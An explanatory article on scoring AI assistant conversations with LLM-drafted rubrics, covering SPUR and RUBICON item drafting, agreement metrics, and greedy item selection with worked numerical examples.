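# Rubric-based evaluation of AI assistant conversations: drafting rubrics with a language model and selecting those that track quality

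## What does it mean to score a conversation with a rubric?

Rubric-based evaluation measures how well conversations between people and an AI assistant go. A language model checks each conversation against a list of short written statements, such as "the assistant gives a code fix", and the results add up to a score. People can write the statements themselves or have a language model draft them from conversations that someone has already marked as good or poor.

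A team that changes its assistant may score conversations with a rubric to find out whether they got better. Developers are often unsure whether their own modifications helped, according to *RUBICON*, Microsoft's announcement of a scoring method of that name. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons provide little evidence because few people press them. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers rated something in about 120 of their roughly 6,300 conversations, or 2%. Reading the logs by hand is slow. It also raises privacy problems, as Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024) point out in *RUBICON*, the paper behind Microsoft's method. Microsoft has since used its rubrics to analyse more than 12,000 debugging conversations, far more than most teams could read.

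### One overall score or separate items

An LLM judge is a large language model with a prompt that tells it to score a conversation or a response. The simplest prompt asks for one overall score. The alternative is to ask about separate rubric items, each of them a single statement about the conversation. The rubric is the whole set of items. (Usage varies: Biyani and colleagues call each single statement a "rubric".)

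*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on open-source software for this kind of scoring, gives several reasons to prefer separate items to a single overall score. A judge that gives only one score may rate a reply with wrong facts higher because it is fluent. With separate items, a team can also check which ones the judge scores reliably, and a failed item points to something to fix. At Microsoft, for example, high scores on items such as "The AI gave a mostly surface-level solution to the problem" led developers to make a debugging assistant investigate more before proposing anything.

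Scoring separate items does not remove the judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers. It also costs more if each item needs its own call to the model, as in *Autorubric*. Biyani and colleagues put up to ten items into one prompt, which is cheaper but may let the score on one item influence another.

### Putting a number on an item

Suppose a developer's program crashes because a customer record has no address. The assistant supplies code to catch the error. The developer replies that the error should not happen in the first place. The assistant then asks for the method that loads the record, finds that it returns nothing for new customers, and writes a corrected version. The developer says that it works.

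The table shows this conversation's scores on three items. The first two are SAT items, which signal satisfaction and add points. The last is a DSAT item, which signals dissatisfaction and subtracts points. The total is the conversation's NetSAT.

| Item | Yes/no | Yes/no, then impact from 1 to 10 | Five-point agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant gives a code fix | yes: +1 | yes, 8: +8 | strongly agree: +10 |
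| The user confirms that the problem is solved | yes: +1 | yes, 9: +9 | strongly agree: +10 |
| The assistant proposes a fix before finding the cause | yes: −1 | yes, 4: −4 | agree: −7.5 |
| NetSAT | 1 | 13 | 12.5 |

The 1–10 version follows *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SPUR method. SPUR's judge first decides whether a pattern is present, then rates how strongly it is likely to affect the user's satisfaction. Biyani and colleagues found that language models gave inconsistent numeric ratings, so their judge picks a phrase from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which a program converts to 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10. They acknowledge that this assumes equal steps between the phrases. An item that does not apply gets a "no" and scores 0 in SPUR, but Biyani and colleagues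 count it as neutral, so an irrelevant SAT item still adds 5 points and an irrelevant DSAT item subtracts 5.

A judge's agreement with reference labels may depend on the rating scale. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on a yes/no item about factual accuracy and 38–58% of the time on four graded items, where it was usually within one step of the label. Because the test had only one yes/no item, the gap may be due as much to the question as to the scale.

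Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied only the scoring scale. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 examples on three scales. Agreement between people and models, where 1 would mean identical scores, was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Agreement varied more with the kind of material. On open-ended questions, it was only 0.517 on the 0–5 scale and was highest on the 0–10 scale. The judges included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have overtaken, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

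### Single responses and whole conversations

Many LLM judges score one response at a time. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), which uses rubric scores to train language models, the judge is given the conversation so far but returns true-or-false verdicts on only the last assistant reply. A judge of a whole conversation can usually also see how the user responded. Lin and colleagues treat repeated rephrasing of a question as a sign of dissatisfaction, and curious follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) uses similar cues, counting thanks in the user's next message in favour of the previous reply and corrections against it.

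These cues are often missing. A user who gets a perfect first answer may leave without replying, and about a third of the conversations in Nam and colleagues' logs had only one user message. Their software detected positive or negative sentiment in only about 8% of all user messages. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) leaves its items on user follow-ups unscored unless the user writes again after a coding agent has finished.

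Users can also complain for reasons other than a bad reply. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two of these, badly written prompts and a model's refusal to answer. A rubric made for one unit, the utterance or the session, may not suit the other. In the tests in *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025), SPUR did relatively poorly at rating satisfaction with individual utterances, perhaps because it was designed for entire sessions.

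### Where the labels come from

A quality label is the judgment of a conversation that the rubric should predict. For search engines, the usual signal of quality was a click on a result. In conversations, people also give feedback in the messages they send, as Microsoft noted in a post about its Copilot web assistant. A user's rating is more direct, but only some users give one. An annotator reads the transcript afterwards and can judge it by an explicit criterion, which for Biyani and colleagues was whether the developer got concrete help with debugging. Task success depends on the outcome, such as whether the program now runs.

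These labels can disagree, even when they come from the same population of users. Lin and colleagues compared ratings with messages over a week of Copilot traffic and found that people tended to praise with the thumbs button and criticize in words, so counting only thumbs would overstate users' satisfaction.

The gap between satisfaction and success can be much wider. In *GAUGE* (2026), three annotators rated 150 transcripts from τ², a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service tasks. In 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, the agent had failed the task. The sample was stratified, so that share does not describe ordinary traffic. Still, the five impressions that the annotators rated, including clarity and perceived helpfulness, correlated only very weakly with success (at most 0.17). Two LLM judges from 2026 closely reproduced the satisfaction ratings. A rubric fitted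 to such ratings could therefore predict them well but be almost useless for judging whether the agent did its job. Nam and colleagues describe the same problem in coding, where a user may be happy with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

### Measuring how well scores match labels

A developer turns a score into a verdict by setting a threshold and classifying every conversation above it as good. Biyani and colleagues tested their rubric on 25 good and 25 poor conversations. Their published percentages imply that it classified 35 conversations as good, 24 correctly and 11 incorrectly.

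Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Here the verdicts are right for 24 good conversations and 14 poor ones, so accuracy is 38 of 50, or 76%. Precision is the share of "good" verdicts that are right, 24 of 35, or 69%. Recall is the share of good conversations that get a "good" verdict, 24 of 25, or 96%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here. F1 falls well below their ordinary average when one of the two is very low.

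The scores depend on which class one counts. The same rubric found only 14 of the 25 poor conversations, a recall of 56%, and a team looking for failures would care most about that number. When most conversations belong to one class, high scores can completely hide a failure to detect the other. Suppose users mark 84 conversations as satisfying and 16 as not. A program that always answers "satisfied" would be 84% accurate, with an F1 of 0.91 for the satisfied class, but would miss all 16 unsatisfying conversations.

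Lin and colleagues partly allow for this by averaging F1 over both classes, weighted by class size. With learned items, GPT-4 scored 75.4 on Copilot conversations, compared with 68.3 when asked directly for a satisfaction score. On SGD, a collection of task-oriented dialogues, it scored 72.6 with the items and 71.9 when asked directly. The items helped in both cases, but by much less on SGD. These results also come from GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

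Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, and needs no threshold. If people give three conversations 1, 2 and 3 points and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the judge scored each conversation 2 points higher than people did. Li and colleagues therefore used the intraclass correlation coefficient, which also penalises a constant offset.

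Cohen's kappa corrects for luck, since two people who label at random will still agree some of the time:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Biyani and colleagues' two annotators agreed on 17 of 20 conversations, and the paper calls this 0.85 "almost perfect". But 0.85 is raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. If both annotators called half the conversations good, expected chance agreement would be 0.5, and kappa would be (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70, which is still decent.

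Raw agreement and kappa can rank pairs of raters differently. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two annotators judged whether chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. They agreed on 62% of labels, with a kappa of 0.25. One of them agreed with a language model on only 52% of labels, but with a higher kappa of 0.29, because the proportions in which those two used the labels made chance agreement less likely. Much of the disagreement between the annotators concerned conversations with no task to complete, such as one where the user only said "Hi".

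When people often disagree, their labels limit what a rubric can achieve. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators picked the more satisfying of two dialogues. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time (kappa 0.189) and with the LLM judges 59.0% of the time (kappa 0.337). Some of the disagreement came from ties, which people declared far more often than the judges did. With ties excluded, agreement rose to 65.1% between annotators and 76.3% between annotators and judges.

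### Held-out conversations

All of these measures overstate a rubric's quality if they are calculated on the conversations used to develop it. If 100 items are unrelated to quality and each is right about half the time, about five of them will match at least eight of the labels on ten conversations by chance. A developer who keeps those five will seem to have found items that are at least 80% accurate, but they will be right only about half the time on new conversations. Drafting carries a similar risk. A model that reads a handful of good conversations may write an item about an incidental feature they share, such as a programming library that came up in most of them.

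The remedy is to test on held-out conversations, which are labeled but not used to draft or select items. Biyani and colleagues had only 100 conversations and held out half. Lin and colleagues had 50,000 from Copilot, learned from 0.8% of them (about 400), tested on 80%, and averaged the results over five splits. Averaging is useful when data are scarce, because in a test of 50 conversations one changed verdict moves accuracy by two percentage points.

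### Drafting many items and keeping a few

Once a developer has labels, a judge and a held-out set, they can build a rubric by search. A language model drafts a pool of candidate items, far more than anyone needs. The judge scores the labelled conversations on them, and the developer keeps a small set whose scores best separate good conversations from poor ones. SPUR and RUBICON, both from 2024 and built on GPT-4, are the leading examples, though only RUBICON tests its items before keeping them. *Rubricon* (2026), a different method despite the name, also selects from drafts, but it drafts five whole rubrics for each task and keeps the one whose items most favour a strong model's responses over a weak model's.

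## How does a language model draft rubric items from labelled conversations?

SPUR and RUBICON both draft items in two stages. A language model first reads one labelled conversation at a time and lists a few reasons it went well or badly. It then condenses the reasons from many conversations into general statements that a judge can apply to new conversations. The methods differ in the task information they give the model and in what they do with the items after the model has written them.

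### SPUR's ten-item lists

Lin and colleagues started with Copilot conversations that users had marked with a like or a dislike. They gave GPT-4 one liked conversation at a time and asked how the user had expressed satisfaction, allowing at most three reasons. For disliked conversations, they changed "satisfaction" to "dissatisfaction". GPT-4 had to base its reasons on the conversation alone, could not mention the like, and could return nothing if it found no sign of satisfaction. These rules matter because the prompt reveals the label, and GPT-4 could otherwise make up a reason to fit it.

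Many of the reasons express the same idea in different words. The roughly 400 training conversations from Copilot could yield up to 1,200 reasons, too many to fit into one prompt for the version of GPT-4 that Lin and colleagues used, so they supplied 100 at a time. GPT-4 wrote a list of ten items from the first batch, then a new list of ten from that list and the second batch together. Lin and colleagues repeated this until they had used all the reasons, and kept the last list. They handled satisfaction and dissatisfaction separately, so the finished rubric has ten SAT items and ten DSAT items.

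The judge scores a new conversation with the yes/no answers and 1–10 impact ratings described earlier. The total is:

score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the SAT items and d₁ to d₁₀ those on the DSAT items, so the total can range from −100 to 100. The judge evaluates only the user's messages and reads the assistant's replies for context.

Lin and colleagues learned a separate rubric for each system they studied. The table shows some items from the rubrics for Copilot and for MWOZ, a collection of conversations with a booking chatbot. Some of the items are shortened.

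| System | SAT items | DSAT items |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | "The user engages in a diverse and lengthy conversation with the AI agent" | "The user changes their topic or query abruptly" |
| Bing Copilot | The user asks follow-up questions "that show curiosity and interest in learning more" | "The user repeats their query or request multiple times" |
| Booking chatbot | "The user confirms their booking details or information with a positive expression" | "The user was misled by the AI's confirmation messages" |
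| Booking chatbot | "The user ends the conversation with a polite farewell" | The user has to ask for basic details that the chatbot should have given |

Six of the SAT items and eight of the DSAT items in the booking chatbot's rubric had no counterpart in the Copilot rubric. The chatbot's rubric also predicted satisfaction with the chatbot better than the Copilot rubric did.

Some of the Copilot items conflict or overlap. One SAT item rewards long conversations on several topics, while a DSAT item penalises abrupt changes of topic, so a user who moves from recipes to tax questions might trigger both. Another SAT item requires that the user never expresses a negative emotion, and a DSAT item covers users who do, so an angry user affects the score twice. Other items combine too many criteria. One describes a user who expects a response that is interactive, engaging, personalised, humorous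 and creative, so it is unclear how the judge should score a conversation in which the user only wanted a joke.

SPUR has no step to catch such problems, because GPT-4 writes and rewrites the list without trying the items on conversations. Even so, when Lin and colleagues checked the finished Copilot rubric, the average score for each of the twenty items differed in the expected direction between liked and disliked conversations.

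### RUBICON's prompts

Nineteen of SPUR's twenty Copilot items begin with "The user". Biyani and colleagues point out that such items are less useful when users give few signs of what they think, and a developer busy with a bug may give none. They kept SPUR's two stages but rewrote the prompts so that the model would also look at what the assistant did and whether the work progressed.

Their extraction prompt describes the assistant's task, which is to investigate the bug, ask for information it lacks, and then provide solutions. A pleasant chat about the weather in Berlin, to use their example, should not count as a good debugging conversation. The model first writes a paragraph that summarises the conversation and identifies the moment when the user would have felt satisfied. It then compares the conversation with an ideal one and gives up to three reasons.

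The model also has to consider how both the user and the assistant helped or hindered progress. In one poor conversation, the assistant could not say which file was missing, partly because the user had not supplied enough information. A method that assessed only the assistant would miss the user's contribution to the problem. Reasons about users can also reveal faults in the product. One such reason was that the assistant could not open a file that a user had linked. From this, the product's developers inferred that users lacked a good way to supply new files, and that some were confusing the debugging assistant with other assistants in the same program.

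The prompts that Biyani and colleagues printed in an April 2024 manuscript do not fully match this design. In the extraction prompt, they still tell the model that the user pressed a like button, as in SPUR, although two of them had assigned the labels themselves. The model might therefore look for a pleased user in a conversation that the annotators had marked as good for other reasons. They also describe using task-specific instructions in the summarising stage, such as attention to whether the assistant located the bug, but the printed summarising prompt never mentions debugging. With that prompt, any detail about the task would have to come from the extracted reasons. Anyone who adapts these prompts should probably correct both points.

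#### Grice's maxims

For the summarising stage, Biyani and colleagues added a general account of good conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice held that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and set out what this requires in four maxims:

- **Quantity:** give as much information as the other person needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** say only what is true and supported by evidence.
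- **Relation:** say things that are relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

The maxims of quantity and manner overlap because both concern length. The prompt separates them by counting units of information. A speaker who gives three units when the listener needs five breaks the maxim of quantity, while one who gives all five but takes far too long breaks the maxim of manner.

The maxims help the model detect faults that no user complained about. In Biyani and colleagues' announcement of RUBICON, two assistants respond to the same error. One explains what the error message means and advises the developer to find out why the operation failed. The other identifies a likely source of the error and asks for the code of a particular method. The first reply could be true, relevant and clear, but it gives the developer too little information to act on. The finished rubric items may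 not mention the maxims.

Biyani and colleagues show one idea drafted with and without the maxims. Without them, the model wrote that the assistant "does not adhere to the user's specific request" about how to format or organise its answer. With them, it wrote that the "assistant's responses are not aligned with the user's expectations." The researchers prefer the second version because it gives a more fundamental account of what went wrong.

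This may not be an improvement. A judge can check whether a user who asked for a table got one, but has to infer what the user expected. Biyani and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that specific items are easier to evaluate than generic ones. However, the broader wording covers more kinds of failure, which could be useful in a rubric of only twenty items. The rubric did worse when they removed the maxims, but they removed the instructions about the user's and assistant's shared responsibility at the same time, so their experiment does not settle the matter.

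#### Short items

Biyani and colleagues found that judges answered complicated items inconsistently, even at a low temperature, which makes a model's output less random. So they told the model to write simple sentences with only one verb each.

The model did not always comply. One learned item reads: "The user expresses gratitude towards the assistant, indicating successful resolution of the bug." A developer may thank the assistant just for trying, which makes the first half of the item true and the second half false. An "agree" from the judge could refer to either half. Two items would be better, one on whether the user thanked the assistant and one on whether the user confirmed the fix.

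### Overwriting a list or adding to a pool

SPUR replaces its list after every batch, whereas RUBICON keeps everything the model has drafted. If b is the number of the batch, the two procedures are:

SPUR: list(b) = summary of [reasons(b) and list(b − 1)]; the rubric is the last list

RUBICON: new items(b) = summary of [reasons(b)], avoiding all earlier items; the candidate pool is the new items from every batch

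RUBICON shows the model the earlier items only so that it can skip points they already cover. The model does not have to drop or merge old items to make room for new ones. Biyani and colleagues choose the final rubric later, based on how the items score on labelled conversations.

Suppose an early batch includes several developers who got stuck because the assistant could not open a file, and SPUR's model writes an item about this. The next batch is mostly about wrong explanations. To stay within ten items, the model may merge the file item into a vague one about unhelpful answers, or drop it. The item then returns only if later reasons suggest it again. The list does not record whether an item came from two conversations or thirty, so the model cannot take that into account when it merges or drops items. Nobody has scored any conversations on the item either, so it may have separated good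 conversations from poor ones better than its replacement does. The final list may also depend on the order of the batches.

Developers of AI agents face a similar problem with the notes an agent accumulates as it works. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a system that stores these notes as separate entries, each with counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful. A model proposes small additions and corrections and leaves the rest unchanged, which preserves what the agent learned earlier. A team that maintains a rubric over several months could do the same by recording how well each item performs and checking that record before deleting anything.

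It is unclear how much SPUR loses by overwriting earlier lists. Biyani and colleagues ran SPUR on their debugging data and got a much smaller separation than with RUBICON, but they had only 50 training conversations. These could yield at most 150 reasons, split about evenly between good and poor conversations. If they used SPUR's batch size of 100, the reasons on each side would have fitted into one batch and no list would have been overwritten. The difference in results would then have to come from the prompts and the selection of items. Many current models accept much longer inputs than the GPT-4 of early 2024, so a developer with a few hundred conversations may no longer need batches, though the model would still be choosing ten items without testing them.

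#### Removing near-duplicates

As the pool grows, it tends to accumulate near-duplicate items. If two versions of an item both separate the labelled conversations well, both may end up in the rubric, and the same fault will count twice. On RUBICON's scale, an assistant that repeats itself could then lose 20 points instead of 10.

Biyani and colleagues therefore give the whole pool to GPT-4 and tell it to remove any items with similar ideas. GPT-4 may miss some pairs. Their example items include both "The assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps without providing new or more specific information" and one about a response that "does not provide new or more specific debugging guidance". GPT-4 also removes items before selection, without seeing any scores, so it may discard the version that works better. A developer could avoid this by scoring the whole pool first and keeping the stronger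 item of each pair, but this would take more calls to the judge.

#### Plausible items that do not separate

Even a distinct, clearly worded item may be useless for telling good conversations from poor ones. Biyani and colleagues illustrate their method with a better and a worse conversation, each scored on six items. The judge gave both conversations the same answer on three of the six items. For instance, it judged that the assistant in each conversation repeated the same diagnostic steps. When the answers are converted to points, the better conversation has a NetSAT of 10 and the worse one has −12.5, and the other three items account for the whole difference.

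This is only one pair, and an item that fails on it may work on others. But the way SPUR and RUBICON draft items makes the problem likely. The model writes SAT items from reasons found in good conversations and DSAT items from reasons found in poor ones, without ever comparing the two groups. If the assistant explains the error message in nearly every conversation, the model may well list this as a strength of the good ones, even though the poor ones have it too.

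### Contrasting extreme cases

In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model compare good and poor conversations directly. At Alibaba, where they work, most conversations are of middling quality, and very good or very bad ones are hard to find. They look for these extremes without human labels by using a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads.

For each conversation, they run the model once with a positive prompt and once with a negative one, and subtract the resulting hidden states. Because both prompts follow the same conversation, the subtraction should cancel out most of what relates to its topic. It leaves a list of numbers, v, from which they calculate a "polarization index":

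index = (standardised length of v) × (distance of v from the average v) / (mean of such distances)

The standardised length is positive when v is longer than average and negative when it is shorter. Sun and colleagues found that longer vectors tended to go with higher satisfaction, and that the vectors for very good and very poor conversations were both far from average in length. A large positive index therefore suggests a very good conversation, and a large negative index suggests a very poor one.

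A larger "teacher" model then reads three conversations from the top and three from the bottom. It works out what the top three have in common and how they differ from the others, then writes a scale from 1 to 5. Since it has seen only the extremes, it has to infer what a 3 would look like. With so few examples, it could easily mistake an accidental difference for an important one. To guard against this, Sun and colleagues produce three drafts from separate sets of conversations and use a model to merge them. The model keeps features that appear in several drafts and removes one-sided descriptions. Experts then refine the result and add rules that matter to the business.

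The result is a graded description, whereas SPUR and RUBICON produce separate items. On a scale for how well users accept the assistant's answers, explicit praise scores 5, a logical follow-up question 4, corrections and repeated questions 2, and insults 1. Jumping between unrelated topics scores a neutral 3, although SPUR's Copilot rubric treats an abrupt change of topic as a sign of dissatisfaction. Either view could be right, depending on the product.

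Sun and colleagues also tell the model to replace specific details with general ones when it merges the drafts. For example, "Python code execution error" should become something like "Output contains factual errors or is non-executable". This suits a chatbot that people use for many purposes, but Biyani and colleagues wanted the opposite for debugging, where developers use the specific wording to see what to fix. A team with a specialised assistant could keep the contrast between high and low cases and leave out the instruction to generalise.

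### Letting experts edit the items

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* uses more human input to draft its rubric for coding agents. The researchers sampled real conversations and runs from SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. They asked o3 and Claude Opus 4, both since superseded, for patterns that distinguished successful from unsuccessful work. Experts then merged suggestions that overlapped, split those that were too broad, and rewrote definitions until the list settled at 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, nine concern the user's response, and two concern technical failures.

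The editing produced much sharper boundaries than SPUR's prompts did. If the agent pursued the wrong goal, the judge marks "misunderstood intention". If it had the right goal but got a detail wrong, and the user says so, the judge marks "correction". An agent is "looping" only if it repeats the same failed action at least three times. Four kinds of user response are easily confused, so the judge normally has to choose one of them, following a fixed order of priority. Separate features cover outages beyond the agent's control and technical problems the agent caused, such as a server it forgot to shut down, which helps to avoid blaming the agent for a network failure.

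RUBICON needs no such editing, but it still relies on people who know the task, since two of its authors wrote the prompt instructions. Experts may make better use of their time by working on the items themselves, where mistakes are easier to see.

A carefully edited item may still fail to track success. The researchers compared outcomes with and without each feature. On tasks with automatic tests, failures such as incomplete implementation and insufficient testing were associated with success rates 14 to 21 percentage points lower. In real use, neither was clearly associated with outcomes. Only three features were associated with significantly worse outcomes in real use: insufficient analysis, misunderstood intention, and requests to remove or undo the agent's work. Four apparent faults, including looping and unrequested additions, were associated with slightly better outcomes. The outcome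 data may explain some of this, since whether a team keeps an agent's code is a noisy measure of how well the agent worked. Even so, a developer could not have identified the reliable features from their definitions alone.

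## How are the items that separate good from poor conversations chosen?

To choose the items for RUBICON, Biyani and colleagues have GPT-4 score the training conversations on every item in the pool. A program then uses these scores to build a rubric, adding one item at a time until the rubric has ten SAT and ten DSAT items.

### NetSAT

The judge's answer on each item becomes a number from 0 to 10, with a minus sign for DSAT items, so a higher number is always better. NetSAT is the total:

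NetSAT = (sum of SAT scores, 0 to 10 each) + (sum of DSAT scores, −10 to 0 each)

With ten items of each kind, NetSAT ranges from −100 to 100, as in SPUR. If no item applies to a conversation, the neutral scores cancel out and its NetSAT is 0.

### Separation and sharpness

A useful rubric gives good conversations higher totals than poor ones. Biyani and colleagues measure this by the separation:

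separation = mean NetSAT of good conversations − mean NetSAT of poor conversations

A rubric with a large separation can still misclassify many individual conversations. Suppose good conversations average 20 points and poor ones average 0, a separation of 20. If every conversation scores within 5 points of its group's average, a threshold of 10 classifies them all correctly. If scores vary by 40 points in either direction, many conversations fall on the wrong side of that threshold.

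RUBICON therefore has a second measure, sharpness, which depends on the rubric's precision at different thresholds. Positive precision is the share of conversations above the threshold that are good, and negative precision is the share of those at or below it that are poor. Raising the threshold tends to increase positive precision, because only the highest-scoring conversations remain above it. Negative precision tends to fall, because more good conversations end up below it.

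The program compares these two curves with a pair of S-shaped curves based on the tanh function, one rising and one falling. Both are centred on the midpoint between the average scores of the two groups:

midpoint = (mean NetSAT of good conversations + mean NetSAT of poor conversations) / 2

fit error = error[tanh(θ − midpoint), positive precision at θ] + error[tanh(−(θ − midpoint)), negative precision at θ]

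Here θ is the threshold, and each error is taken over the whole range of thresholds. A low fit error is supposed to mean that precision changes quickly around the midpoint, leaving few scores in doubt. The formulas omit the scaling factors that bring tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, into the same range as precision, so the calculation can't be reproduced from them alone.

The published paper also wrongly describes positive precision as the fraction of truly good conversations that the rubric labels correctly, which is recall. An April 2024 draft by Biyani and colleagues defines it correctly, and the rest of the method only works with that definition. For example, they point out that a very high threshold gives high positive precision, whereas it would push recall towards zero.

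### The greedy loop

The program has to combine separation and fit error into one objective, with a weight α that controls how much the fit matters. Here the paper contradicts itself. The text describes choosing the item that minimises a weighted sum, but the pseudo-code chooses the item that maximises it. In both cases the sum is separation plus α times the fit error. Minimising it would favour items that separate the groups badly, and maximising it would reward a bad fit. The consistent reading is to maximise

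objective = separation − α × fit error

The rubrics that Biyani and colleagues report have high separation, so their program probably did something like this. On this reading, the selection works as follows:

1. Start with an empty rubric.
2. Try adding each remaining item in turn, and calculate the objective for the enlarged rubric.
3. Keep the item that gives the highest value.
4. Repeat until the rubric has ten SAT items and ten DSAT items. When one kind reaches its limit, consider only the other.
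5. Use the midpoint of the finished rubric as the threshold for classifying new conversations.

This is a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time and never undoes an earlier one. Checking every possible rubric would take far too long, because there are about 10 billion ways to choose ten SAT items from a pool of 50, and each could be combined with any choice of DSAT items.

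Biyani and colleagues choose α by five-fold cross-validation. In general, this means dividing the training conversations into five groups, selecting items with four of them, and testing the result on the fifth. After each group has been the test group, the developer keeps the α with the best average performance. Biyani and colleagues do not say which performance measure they used. With 50 training conversations, each test group would have only ten, so the choice of α could easily depend on one or two conversations.

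The loop also has no rule for stopping early. If the pool contains exactly ten DSAT items, all ten enter the rubric, including any that penalise good conversations more than poor ones. A developer could avoid this by stopping when no remaining item improves the objective. Reconsidering earlier choices would also help, since an item that looked best at the start may add little once others are included. *Rubricon* includes a pruning step of this kind, which removes items that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

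### Why separation cannot detect duplicates

NetSAT is a sum, so the separation of a rubric is the sum of the separations of its items:

separation(rubric) = separation(item 1) + separation(item 2) + … + separation(item 20)

An item therefore adds the same amount whatever else is in the rubric. Without the sharpness term, the greedy loop would sort the items by their individual separations and take the top ten of each kind. This would give the largest possible separation, but a paraphrase of an existing item would get full credit for information the rubric already has.

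In a small example of the problem, conversations G1 and G2 are good, and P1 and P2 are poor. Item A is "the assistant gives a code fix", item B is "the assistant repeats advice that the user has rejected", and item C is a paraphrase of B.

| Items | G1 | G2 | P1 | P2 | Separation | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (SAT) | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 |
| B (DSAT) | 0 | −2.5 | −10 | −5 | 6.25 | −4.375 |
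| C (DSAT) | 0 | −2.5 | −10 | −2.5 | 5 | −3.75 |
| B + A | 10 | 5 | −7.5 | 0 | 11.25 | 1.875 |
| B + C | 0 | −5 | −20 | −7.5 | 11.25 | −8.125 |

B has the largest separation, so it goes in first. A and C then tie, because each adds 5. With B and A, both good conversations are above the midpoint and both poor ones are below it. With B and C, P2 scores −7.5, which is above the midpoint of −8.125, so the rubric classifies it as good.

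B alone would have sorted all four conversations correctly. Adding C nearly doubles the separation but makes the classification worse, because P1 receives the maximum penalty on both items. Its total of −20 lowers both the average for poor conversations and the midpoint. A threshold of −6 would still have sorted all four correctly, so a developer who chose the threshold by counting mistakes would have avoided this error.

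To reduce duplicates, GPT-4 removes similar items from RUBICON's pool before selection, though it may miss some. The separate budgets for SAT and DSAT items also help. If this rubric had room for one of each, it would have to use A. But the budgets don't help when a paraphrase of one DSAT item competes with a DSAT item about a different fault. They also don't ensure that the two kinds of item provide independent evidence. In RUBICON's final rubric, the SAT and DSAT scores have a correlation of −0.69, so conversations that score high on one tend to score low on the other.

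#### Does the sharpness term help?

The fit error depends on the totals, so it can distinguish B + A from B + C, but it may rank the wrong pair higher. With B + A, both precisions are 100% at any threshold between 0 and 5. The tanh curves are only at half their height at the midpoint, so the program counts this clean gap as an error.

The size of the effect depends on the missing scaling factors. If the tanh curves are steep enough to act as steps and run from 50% to 100%, the mean squared error between the lowest and highest totals, summed over the two curves, is about 0.09 for B + A and 0.07 for B + C. The sharpness term would then favour the pair that misclassifies P2.

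Other scaling factors could reverse this, and precision curves based on four conversations are very coarse. In Biyani and colleagues' experiment, adding the term let the rubric label more conversations with high precision. Still, a developer who wants a rubric that classifies well could add the number of misclassified training conversations, or the gap between the two groups' scores, directly to the objective.

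#### Rewarding what an item adds

A greedy loop can avoid duplicates if its objective rewards only what is new. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested how much avoiding duplicates could matter. They had GPT-5.6 Sol draft items for judging due-diligence reports on mergers and other business deals, then compared the items with senior professionals' rubrics. On four held-out tasks, the full pools of drafted items covered 87.6% of the professionals' criteria on average. They then examined how many of these criteria would still be covered if a developer kept only 60 items.

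One method ranked items by how similar each was to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, on the assumption that a point the model raised repeatedly was probably important. The top 60 items covered only 34.9% of the professionals' criteria. A greedy method, which always added the item that covered the most remaining criteria, reached the full 87.6%.

Much of this difference may have causes other than avoiding duplicates. The greedy method had access to the professionals' rubric, which a developer would not have in practice. The individual ranking favoured items with close neighbours, which made it especially likely to pick near-duplicates. The goal was also to match an expert's list rather than to separate good work from poor. Still, the result shows that a developer can draft nearly all the right items and then lose most of them in selection.

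*SPADE* (2024) takes another approach to choosing checks for the output of a language model. It uses labelled examples and looks for the smallest set of checks that meets two conditions:

- The checks catch at least a chosen share of the bad outputs.
- They wrongly reject no more than a chosen share of the good ones.

An output fails if it fails any of the chosen checks. SPADE finds the set with integer linear programming, a standard technique for making many yes-or-no choices under fixed limits. The smallest set leaves out duplicates because they catch no new failures. In the example above, if a score of −5 or below counts as a failure, item B catches both poor conversations and passes both good ones, so SPADE's rule could keep B alone. The rule suits requirements that every conversation should meet, but it is less suitable for items such as "the user thanks the assistant", whose absence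 does not make a conversation bad.

#### When greedy selection works

*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) gives conditions under which greedy selection is provably close to the best possible. The paper applies them to choosing a few benchmarks to represent many, but they also hold for other selection problems. The objective must be zero for an empty selection and never decrease when an item is added, and the gain from adding any given item must never increase as the selection grows.

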